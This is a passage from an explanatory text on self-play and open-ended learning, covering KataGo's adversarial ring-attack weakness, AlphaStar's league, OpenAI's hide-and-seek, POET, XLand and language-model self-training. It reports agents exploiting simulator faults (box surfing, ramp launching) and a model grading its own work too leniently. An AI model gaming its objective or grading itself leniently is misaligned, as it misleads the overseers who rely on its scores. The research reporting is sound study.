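In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 a new network trained this way won all 50 games against the original attacker using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the new network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

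Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained one reason the repair was slow. The network learned from results, so it had to recognise lost positions near the end before it could recognise the earlier positions that led to them. It had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the ring's capture, so an attacker who made the loss inevitable many moves in advance could still succeed.

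*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied three defences. The first was further training on known ring positions, which the researchers tested by attacking later KataGo networks that had received it. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the updated KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A plausible cause of the blind spot was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods.

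| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
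| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are not directly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training. For example, the rise between May and December 2023 came after further training of the attacker and doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. More search still helped KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 network lost 27% of its games against the retrained ring attack at 65,536 visits.

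In the "gift" attack, which uses no ring, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had been dead. The mistake is surprising because KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

The clearest evidence of what training against attacks can achieve comes from the nine-round defence, in which each round produced a network that beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time, given moderate search. But the final attacker still beat the final network 42% of the time at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter as much computing. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions also learned a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computing, but only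 4% at 4,096 visits. These rings look much alike to humans, who can defend against the others once they have learned to defend against one, but the networks learned each variation largely separately.

Defence did improve in one respect, because attackers needed more computing per win than against the 2022 network. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a way of generating many varied attacks with less computing might eventually close the gap.

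The vision transformer also lost, so a program can have the weakness without using convolution. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program whose opponent has the same habits has little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions. That fits the evidence, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The transformer also learned by self-play, so the weakness could come from deep learning more generally. A direct test would compare the transformer with an equally strong program trained against more varied opponents.

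### How far "superhuman" reaches

KataGo has continued to improve, and its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks only up to the May 2024 version, so their results don't show whether the newest versions still misjudge rings. Each earlier repair failed against a retrained attacker, so it would be unwise to assume the problem is gone without trying again to exploit it.

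In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported the terms in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The handicap gave Shin a lead of about 17 points at the start, and he had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, after playing a long corner sequence that reduced the open space in which KataGo could catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

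Three handicap games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that KataGo is stronger than the best human in ordinary play by a limited margin. Shin received two stones, while Pelrine, a far weaker player, had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine. This difference comes from the positions the two players aimed for and has little to do with their strength.

AlphaGo Zero's ratings reflected real progress, because it also beat AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, two programs from outside its self-play loop that had beaten the best professionals. "Superhuman" fairly described its play against strong players trying to play good Go. But a win rate is an average over the positions that opponents happen to create, so it can miss weaknesses in positions that rarely arise. KataGo, for example, had played more than 50 million training games, and years of games against people, before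 anyone deliberately led it into positions with a ring-shaped group of stones.

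## AlphaStar and hide-and-seek: self-play among many kinds of opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no choice is best. KataGo, the ring attacker and human players formed a similar cycle. Researchers had to search for that cycle in Go, but in some games cycles are so common that ordinary self-play can run forever without producing a stronger player.

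### How self-play can go round in circles

A payoff table lists how each strategy does against every other. In this one, 1 is a win for the strategy on the left, −1 is a loss and 0 is a draw.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a player starts by always choosing rock, and each round of training finds the best reply to its latest version. The first round produces paper, the second scissors and the third rock again. Version 300 plays rock, like the original, and loses to version 1. Anyone who compared only neighbouring versions would miss this and see steady progress, because each version beats the one before it in every game, but a payoff table of all the versions would reveal it.

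In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens. They write φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w. A game is transitive if every player has a rating f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In a transitive game, a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play works. In a cyclic game, a player's losses to some opponents exactly offset its wins against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. An Elo rating is a single number, so it cannot represent the cyclic part.

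One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the player trains against a mixture of all its past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this ideal. It is the average amount that the best possible opponent would win against the strategy. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. Playing rock half the time and the others a quarter each has an exploitability of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0. In a large game, researchers can't find the best possible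 opponent directly. They can only train an attacker and measure how much it wins, and a better attacker might win more.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. It has many cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. For example, an early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy, that player may outgrow one who spends heavily on defences, and the defences may stop the early attack. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top human league in 2019.

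AlphaStar first learned to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The researchers then trained 12 agents by reinforcement learning, four for each of the game's three "races", with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They regularly froze copies of the agents and added them to a league of possible opponents, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. There were three kinds of agent:

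- The three main agents were the ones meant to become strong. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15% were against old exploiters and players that they had forgotten how to beat.
- The three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When one beat all three of them in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the imitation stage.
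- The six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They trained against all the frozen players, and sometimes restarted too.

An exploiter could rely on one trick without having to play well in general. Once a copy of it joined the league, the main agents had to learn to defeat that trick.

AlphaStar also chose opponents by difficulty. If x is an agent's chance of beating a frozen player, AlphaStar usually picked that player with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where p is positive and a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. If opponents were picked uniformly, a third of the games would be against a player the agent nearly always beats, and the agent could learn to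 ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the weight was x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength.

### What the league achieved

AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official server, with limits on its view of the map and its rate of actions. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players, compared with 84% after the imitation stage alone. These games were a good outside test of its ordinary strength, but opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it over repeated play.

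To find out what the league contributed, the AlphaStar team removed parts of the system in smaller experiments on one map with one race. They rated the main agents against a set of test opponents and compared whole leagues by relative population performance. This measure uses a payoff matrix P, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that player i of league A beats player j of league B. The vectors p and q give the proportions of players from leagues A and B that are hardest to exploit. Relative population performance is league A's win rate when players are drawn in these proportions, pᵀPq, so 50% means that the leagues are equal.

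For example, suppose league A contains only rock and paper, while league B contains rock, paper and scissors. A's safest mixture is one-third rock and two-thirds paper, and B's best reply is two-thirds paper and one-third scissors. If a draw counts as half a win, A scores 33% and B scores 67%. B's advantage comes entirely from having scissors, which A lacks.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
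|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding exploiters improved the main agents' ratings, but it had a much larger effect on how hard the league as a whole was to exploit. Agents trained by pure self-play, which played only their latest versions, forgot how to beat some of their predecessors, and this was not visible in their Elo ratings. They reached an Elo of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for agents that also played past versions. But their lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that also played past versions.

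The payoff matrix for the full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. A cycle counted only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the least exploitable mixture of league players consisted mostly of recent ones. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, a later analysis of 888 of the league's agents, found that many of the specialised exploiters formed a separate cluster. The exploiters thus seem to account for most of the cycles, while the main agents made lasting progress.

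But AlphaStar depended heavily on human games. In the smaller experiments, a version with no human data had an Elo of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. Imitation alone reached 936. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1,540 when imitation was followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded them for following human strategies and penalized them for straying too far from human play. Random exploration rarely discovers a good new strategy in StarCraft, because an agent that has learned to fight on the ground does worse when it first tries aircraft, and would need thousands of well-chosen actions to benefit from them. The league was good at selecting and countering strategies, but people had supplied many of the strategies it began with.

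The league also needed a lot of computing power. *TStarBot-X (2020)* describes an attempt to reproduce it on a smaller scale. Training the exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar's took more than 10 days per training period. With fewer steps, they were too weak to challenge the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved.

### Hide-and-seek and its six phases

OpenAI tried self-play in a simulated physical world, with no human examples. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, at every step, each hider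 received a reward of 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, and neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

| Phase | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
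| 4 | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock the spare boxes before building | Later |

Each new strategy defeated the other team's old one, which gave that team a new problem to solve. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with phase 4. Box surfing was possible because agents could move themselves even when they were not standing on the ground. An agent that climbed a locked ramp onto a box and held on to the box could move itself and the box together.

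OpenAI's list of other exploits, which Packt Hub reproduced, includes hiders forcing ramps out of the arena by abusing the way the simulator handled contact, and seekers running at a ramp against a wall to launch themselves upwards. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly, until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the arena. As with Eurisko's fleets, these exploits made the agents better at winning under the rules as programmed, but some would be useless in the physical world. The last two phases depended on the fault that allowed surfing, so a more accurate simulator might have produced only four phases.

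Variety in the arena also mattered. In one-against-one games with seven boxes of fixed shape, all six phases appeared when the walls varied at random, but only two appeared without walls. Competition alone could not keep producing new phases in a world with limited objects and actions, and Baker and colleagues thought the agents were unlikely to go beyond the six.

### Why reward could not show progress

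Each team's reward is always the opposite of the other's, so rewards can stay flat while both teams improve, as a win rate can in self-play. A team's reward can even fall after it learns something useful. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to stop box surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock every box.

Elo ratings can show that new agents beat old ones, but Baker and colleagues noted that the ratings do not distinguish learning a new skill from improving an old one. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, which helped to identify the phases. But the total distance a box travels does not show where the agents took it or why, and researchers would have to design new statistics for every new environment.

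They therefore proposed transfer tests, in which agents trained on hide-and-seek learn a different task in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with untrained ones and with agents trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely encountered. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three of the five tests: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploration agents at tracking how many boxes had gone behind each wall.

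In the last test, the agents had to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents reached the same final score as agents that started untrained but learned slightly more slowly, even though hiders had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* suggests that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. This explanation is plausible, but the tests did not establish it.

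The researchers also tested agents from each phase. Agents from phase 6 did 20% better than those from phase 1 at returning to the start, which requires memory and navigation, and performance rose with every phase. Counting was best in phase 1 and then declined. On the two building tasks, agents from phase 1, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones, so the advances in strategy had not improved general building skill.

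### Language models that play each other

The same measurement problem arises when language models learn by playing games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. At step 16, the model won 52.3% of games against its version from 16 training steps earlier, and at step 384 it won 50.9%. A second model, trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%. Liu and colleagues take the first model's steady win rate as a sign that it was still being challenged, and the second model's rise as a sign that it was exploiting a fixed opponent. But a model that had stopped learning, or was cycling through the same strategies, would also win about half its games against its recent self.

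Transfer is again the better evidence. Self-play raised the average score of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, more than training against fixed opponents did. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games (2025)* also found self-play the most effective way to choose opponents. The gains were much smaller for models that had already received further training (2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model). Part of the larger gain may therefore come from base models learning to use abilities they already had.

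Self-play could also damage reasoning. The two sides of a game often have unequal chances of winning, so SPIRAL compares each result with the average for that game and side. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average benchmark score fell from 44% to 40%.

More varied games improve transfer, just as more varied arenas produced more phases in hide-and-seek. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games, and accepted each one only if a second model's independent version produced the same results. They then trained a small model to imitate a larger one playing the games against itself. With the number of example games held fixed, the small model's average over 13 benchmarks rose from 59.1% with 4 families of games to 63.5% with 23. Further self-play was less reliable. Starting from 62.5%, the average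 reached 64.9% with a new method of comparing results across games. With SPIRAL's method, it peaked at 62.7%, usually within 40 steps, and then fell well below 62.5%.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), by Hennes, Li and colleagues, also uses payoff tables, but has a language model write the game strategies as readable programs. In each round, the method computes a payoff table for the existing programs, finds their equilibrium mixture and asks the model for a program that beats it. The researchers tested the resulting strategies in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, some of which have patterns that a good opponent can exploit. The version that was hardest to exploit lost by 25 throws to its toughest opponent and won by 50 on average. Another version lost by 38 at worst but won by 160 on average, so the better choice depends on whether the worst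 case or the average matters more. A new opponent might beat either version by more, since the worst cases cover only these 43 programs. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) avoids that uncertainty by using games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

The choice of opponents affects both what a player learns and how good it appears. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained small neural networks by league self-play on the card game Exploding Kittens. The networks beat two open-weight language models, which had no training on the game, by 8.5 to 1 and 6.5 to 1. Training against fixed outside opponents as well made agents the hardest for outside opponents to beat, but those agents finished 17.7th out of 20 on average in a playoff among the trained agents. In a separate tournament of 50 agents, the one that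 won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. Among the top 20, 15% of possible groups of three formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

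## POET and XLand: learning in worlds that the system generates

Hide-and-seek stopped producing new phases in an arena with a limited stock of objects, so an obvious next step is to let the loop build new arenas too. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) does this with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It keeps a collection of courses, each with its own walker, and improves the walkers while adding harder courses.

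### How POET makes and solves its courses

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) gave the walker four motors, ten range sensors and a small neural network to control it. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. POET starts with one flat course and an untrained walker, then repeats four steps.

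1. Mutate. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and change some of the numbers that describe it, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps or the roughness of the ground.
2. Filter. POET discards a new course if the walker it assigns there scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to those least like the courses it already has.
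3. Train. Each walker practises on its own course. The training algorithm tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the weights towards the copies that score best.
4. Transfer. At intervals, POET tries the other walkers on each course, both as they are and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

When the collection is full, the oldest course makes room for a new one.

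Transfer was essential. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees, which worked well enough there. A mutated copy of the course had small stumps, and the walker kept stumbling on them until it learned to stand up and jump. POET later moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses in their hardest class.

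To test whether a walker could learn POET's courses without the detours, the researchers trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same algorithm. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 among high stumps, all far below the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

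A second comparison used a conventional curriculum, which started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles towards the target course. Agents trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes, but fell well short in the other two. In the hardest class, the tallest stumps were at least 1.2 times as high as in a standard version of the task, the widest gaps were at least twice as wide, and the ground was at least 4.5 times as rough.

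Both comparisons favour POET to some extent. POET had already solved all the target courses, and nobody can direct it to solve a particular course. The curriculum's training budget also matched only the line of courses that led to the target, and left out branches of POET's run that contributed nothing to it. A stricter test would fix some hard courses in advance and give each method POET's full budget. Direct training had clearly got stuck, though, so more of it might not have helped.

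### Counting new problems with ANNECS

POET can mutate courses forever, so the number of new courses is no better a sign of progress than the number of new program sequences was in Tierra. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, proposed a stricter count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

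- When POET created it, it was neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers from the whole run so far, including retired ones.
- The system later solved it.

Suppose POET creates ten courses. Earlier walkers can already cross six, two are too hard to solve, and POET eventually solves one of the remaining two. ANNECS then rises by one.

The original POET's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way it describes a course, as a short list of numbers covering a few types of obstacle, each with a maximum size. After a long run, most new settings produce either a variation on a course that some earlier walker can cross or a course that no walker can cross, and neither adds to the count.

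Enhanced POET instead describes the ground with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can keep getting more detailed. Because courses no longer had a fixed list of features to compare, POET needed a new way to decide which ones were novel. The new method runs all current and retired walkers on a course and ranks them. The course is novel if this ranking differs from the rankings on other courses. For example, a walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps.

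With these changes and a stricter rule for transfers, ANNECS kept rising through all 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. Because they changed the course description, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, the comparison can't prove that the old description alone caused the plateau. That explanation is still convincing, because a few obstacle types with maximum sizes allow only a limited number of different problems. Wang and colleagues expect the new curve to flatten eventually too, once POET has found every kind of ground that this particular body can cross.

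ANNECS is a better measure than a walker's score, which can stay level while the courses get harder. But it counts a small variation the same as a major new challenge, and it depends on the limits people set for "too easy" and "too hard". It also doesn't measure how widely useful any one walker is. POET's walkers are specialists, and a run can solve hundreds of courses without producing a walker that could cope with most of them.

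### Choosing worlds by regret

Other researchers wanted a single agent that could handle many worlds, which makes the choice of training worlds more important. Picking the worlds where the agent does worst fails because impossible worlds always come out on top. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed picking worlds by regret, the gap between the best possible result in a world and the agent's own result:

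Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

Here θ is a world, such as a particular maze, and π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions. U_θ is the expected total reward in that world, and π*_θ is the best policy there. Regret is zero both in an impossible maze, where even the best policy fails, and in a maze the agent has mastered.

The best policy is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent to stand in for it. In their method, PAIRED, a third network builds the mazes and receives as its reward the second agent's best score over several attempts minus the first agent's average score. In the invented example below, an agent scores more for reaching the goal quickly than for reaching it slowly.

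| Maze | Best possible | Second agent | First agent | True regret | PAIRED's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Winding maze | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The builder gets the most reward from the short detour, the easiest maze that only the second agent can solve. Once the first agent learns it, the builder has to move on to longer detours, which produces a curriculum. The estimate can mislead, however, because the winding maze in the last row has a solution that neither agent can find yet, so it gets the same estimate as a maze with the goal walled off.

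Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed to be difficult. In two of these, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained on random mazes never reached it, and agents trained against a builder rewarded only for their failures reached it in 10% and 0% of attempts.

Training a network to build good mazes is hard, so later methods mostly search for high-regret worlds instead. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), combines regret with POET's mutations. It makes small edits to worlds with high estimated regret and keeps the edited worlds whose estimated regret is also high. On POET's terrain, ACCEL trained a single walker and generated courses in the hardest class using less than 0.5% as much simulated experience as POET.

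That walker solved 12% of a fresh sample of the hardest courses, compared with 1% and 2% for walkers from two other methods. It did poorly on six settings from courses that POET's specialists had solved, although it faced a new layout each time, whereas each specialist had practised on a single layout. ACCEL therefore uses much less compute to train a general walker, but it doesn't replace POET's ability to produce specialists.

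### When the regret estimate is wrong

ACCEL has no second agent, and estimates regret from errors in the agent's own predictions of its reward. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that such estimates are unreliable. One common version averages R_max − V over an attempt, where R_max is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that world and V is the reward it currently predicts.

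Suppose an agent solves a maze every time and earns 1, but predicts only 0.6 because it sees so little of the maze at once. The estimated regret is 1 - 0.6 = 0.4, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. In a solvable maze where it has always earned 0, the same formula gives at most 0. In a simulated robot navigation task, this estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could learn from a world, but correlated slightly with its success rate. Much of the training therefore went to worlds the agent had already mastered.

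Rutherford and colleagues instead chose worlds by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 for a world the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves. The score is simple, but measuring p takes extra trial runs, and the score only suits tasks with a clear success or failure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses it, and Absolute Zero uses a related reward for coding tasks.

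Rutherford and colleagues objected to the usual tests on a few hand-designed levels because the choice of levels is arbitrary and reveals little about the worst case. To compare the methods, they instead sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, found those where each agent did worst, and ran the agent on them again. With a single robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole sample, but agents trained on levels chosen by learnability did better on their worst levels. A method that used nearly exact regret, which was possible because the researchers gave it only solvable levels, also did well. This suggests that the other regret-based methods did worse because they estimated regret poorly, not because regret is a bad way to choose levels.

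*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stop even when regret is calculated exactly. Its example includes two T-shaped corridors that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn −1. The best the agent can do across both is to guess, which gives 0 on average, so its regret in each corridor is 1 − 0 = 1, and training can't reduce both. Solving an ordinary maze in this example gives a reward of 0.9, so regret there is never above 0.9. A builder that maximises regret will therefore offer only the two corridors, even if the agent still can't solve the ordinary mazes. To avoid this, Beukman and colleagues fix the agent's behaviour in the corridors, then minimise regret over the remaining worlds, and repeat the process until they have covered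 every world.

### XLand's worlds and games

DeepMind's XLand generates the rules of its games as well as the terrain. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built each task from three parts:

- A world, which is a three-dimensional landscape of tiles with movable objects and starting positions for up to three players.
- A game, which gives each player a goal made from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow pyramid, joined by AND, OR and NOT.
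- The other players, whose behaviour can make the same game easy or hard.

Each task lasts 900 time steps, and a player earns a reward of 1 for every step at which its goal holds. Hide-and-seek, for example, needs only one relation for each player, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen. A landscape of nine by nine tiles can be laid out in more than 10¹⁶ ways, and about 200 relations can be combined into more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The second figure counts games with different reward rules, though, and many of these games require much the same behaviour.

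Most random tasks are of little use for training. The agent might start next to the object it needs, or have no way of reaching it. DeepMind's system therefore ran some trial games before accepting a task. It kept the task if the agent seldom scored highly but usually did better than a simple baseline policy, and if that policy did badly. These conditions exclude tasks that are already easy, tasks that are still too hard, and tasks that give high rewards whatever the agent does. As the agent improved, different tasks met the conditions. Stooke and colleagues found this selection particularly important, and training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not succeed.

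### Scores, percentiles and held-out games

Raw rewards in XLand are not comparable between tasks. A player that starts beside its target might collect almost 900 points, while one that has to search for most of the game might collect 50 at best. An average of raw scores would mostly reflect the first kind of task. DeepMind therefore divided each score by a reference score for that task, set by the strongest agents so far, and compared agents by percentile across many tasks.

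Suppose agent A has a normalised score of 0.9 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth, while agent B has 0.7 on all ten. A has the higher average (0.81 against 0.7) and the higher median, but B scores higher at the lowest percentile because it never fails completely. The aim was to raise scores at every percentile, so that an agent could not offset failure on some tasks by excelling at others. The reference scores used for normalisation changed with each new generation of agents, so a score of 1 means that an agent matches the best agents found so far, which may be well below the best possible play.

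The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a human could solve, but this is a low bar because satisfying the goal for a single time step is enough. Its results on the hand-written games are more informative. It played a version of capture the flag well without further training, although that game was not among the 700,000 it had trained on. It also did well at hide-and-seek and tag. In unfamiliar situations it often experimented until it reached a rewarding state, and it sometimes used objects as simple tools.

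About 30 minutes of further training on a new task could also greatly improve the agent's results, while agents trained on it from scratch often failed completely. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the results from OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. But the held-out games shared their objects, relations and controls with the training games. Momennejad and Raileanu object that POET and XLand each vary tasks within one family of worlds, which leaves open whether their agents could transfer anything they learned to a fundamentally different family.

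DeepMind's AdA, introduced in 2023, learned in a version of XLand with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent had several attempts at each task and had to discover the rules by experiment. Training again favoured tasks at the edge of its ability. On hand-written tasks it had never seen, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people did. Its weights stayed fixed during these attempts. It adapted by using its memory of earlier attempts and kept nothing once the task was over, so the adaptation was not lasting self-improvement.

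### Worlds and tasks from language models

SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent from November 2025, uses the Gemini language model to follow instructions in three-dimensional video games. It first learns from recordings of human players, then continues training in new games without human data. Gemini proposes a task and estimates how well the agent did, and the scored attempts become training data for the next version. DeepMind reported that later versions succeeded at tasks earlier ones had failed. DeepMind also ran this loop in worlds from Genie 3, a model that turns a text description into a scene an agent can explore.

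Worlds like these avoid the limit that POET and XLand share, because no programmer has to list the possible obstacles or relations. But they lack a reliable way to judge success. XLand's code could check whether a player was holding the purple sphere. Genie 3 produces only images, with no underlying record of the objects in the scene, so another model has to judge success from the images. That model may be too lenient, as Zhou's model was when it graded its own mathematics.

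Language models can also adjust a conventional generator while the judge stays fixed. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to guide several agents across a grid without collisions or falls into holes. After each round of training, the model read a breakdown of its failures and chose settings for the next 4,000 puzzles. For each of eight grid sizes, it set the share of puzzles, the proportion of holes and how often an agent would have to wait for another to pass. Ordinary code generated the puzzles and checked the answers.

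The training puzzles had two agents, and the held-out tests had three, four or five.

| Agents in the puzzle | Before training | Random settings | Settings chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8% | 40.4% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 15.1% | 18.7% |

The figures are the share of answers that got every agent to its goal safely. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from reinforcement learning with random settings, but choosing the settings added a worthwhile amount. Chen and colleagues also found that the model chose better settings after training than before. This is a sign of recursive improvement, because practice at solving puzzles had made the model better at planning its own training. However, the scope for further improvement is narrow, because the model controls only three settings for each of eight grid sizes and, like the original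 POET, can't add a kind of obstacle that its generator lacks.

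## Language models trained on their own votes and judgments

POET and XLand generated their own tasks and used ordinary code to judge the results. In other loops, people supply the questions and a language model grades its own answers. Such a loop needs no answer key, so in principle it could continue with questions that nobody knows how to answer.

### Rewarding the most common answer

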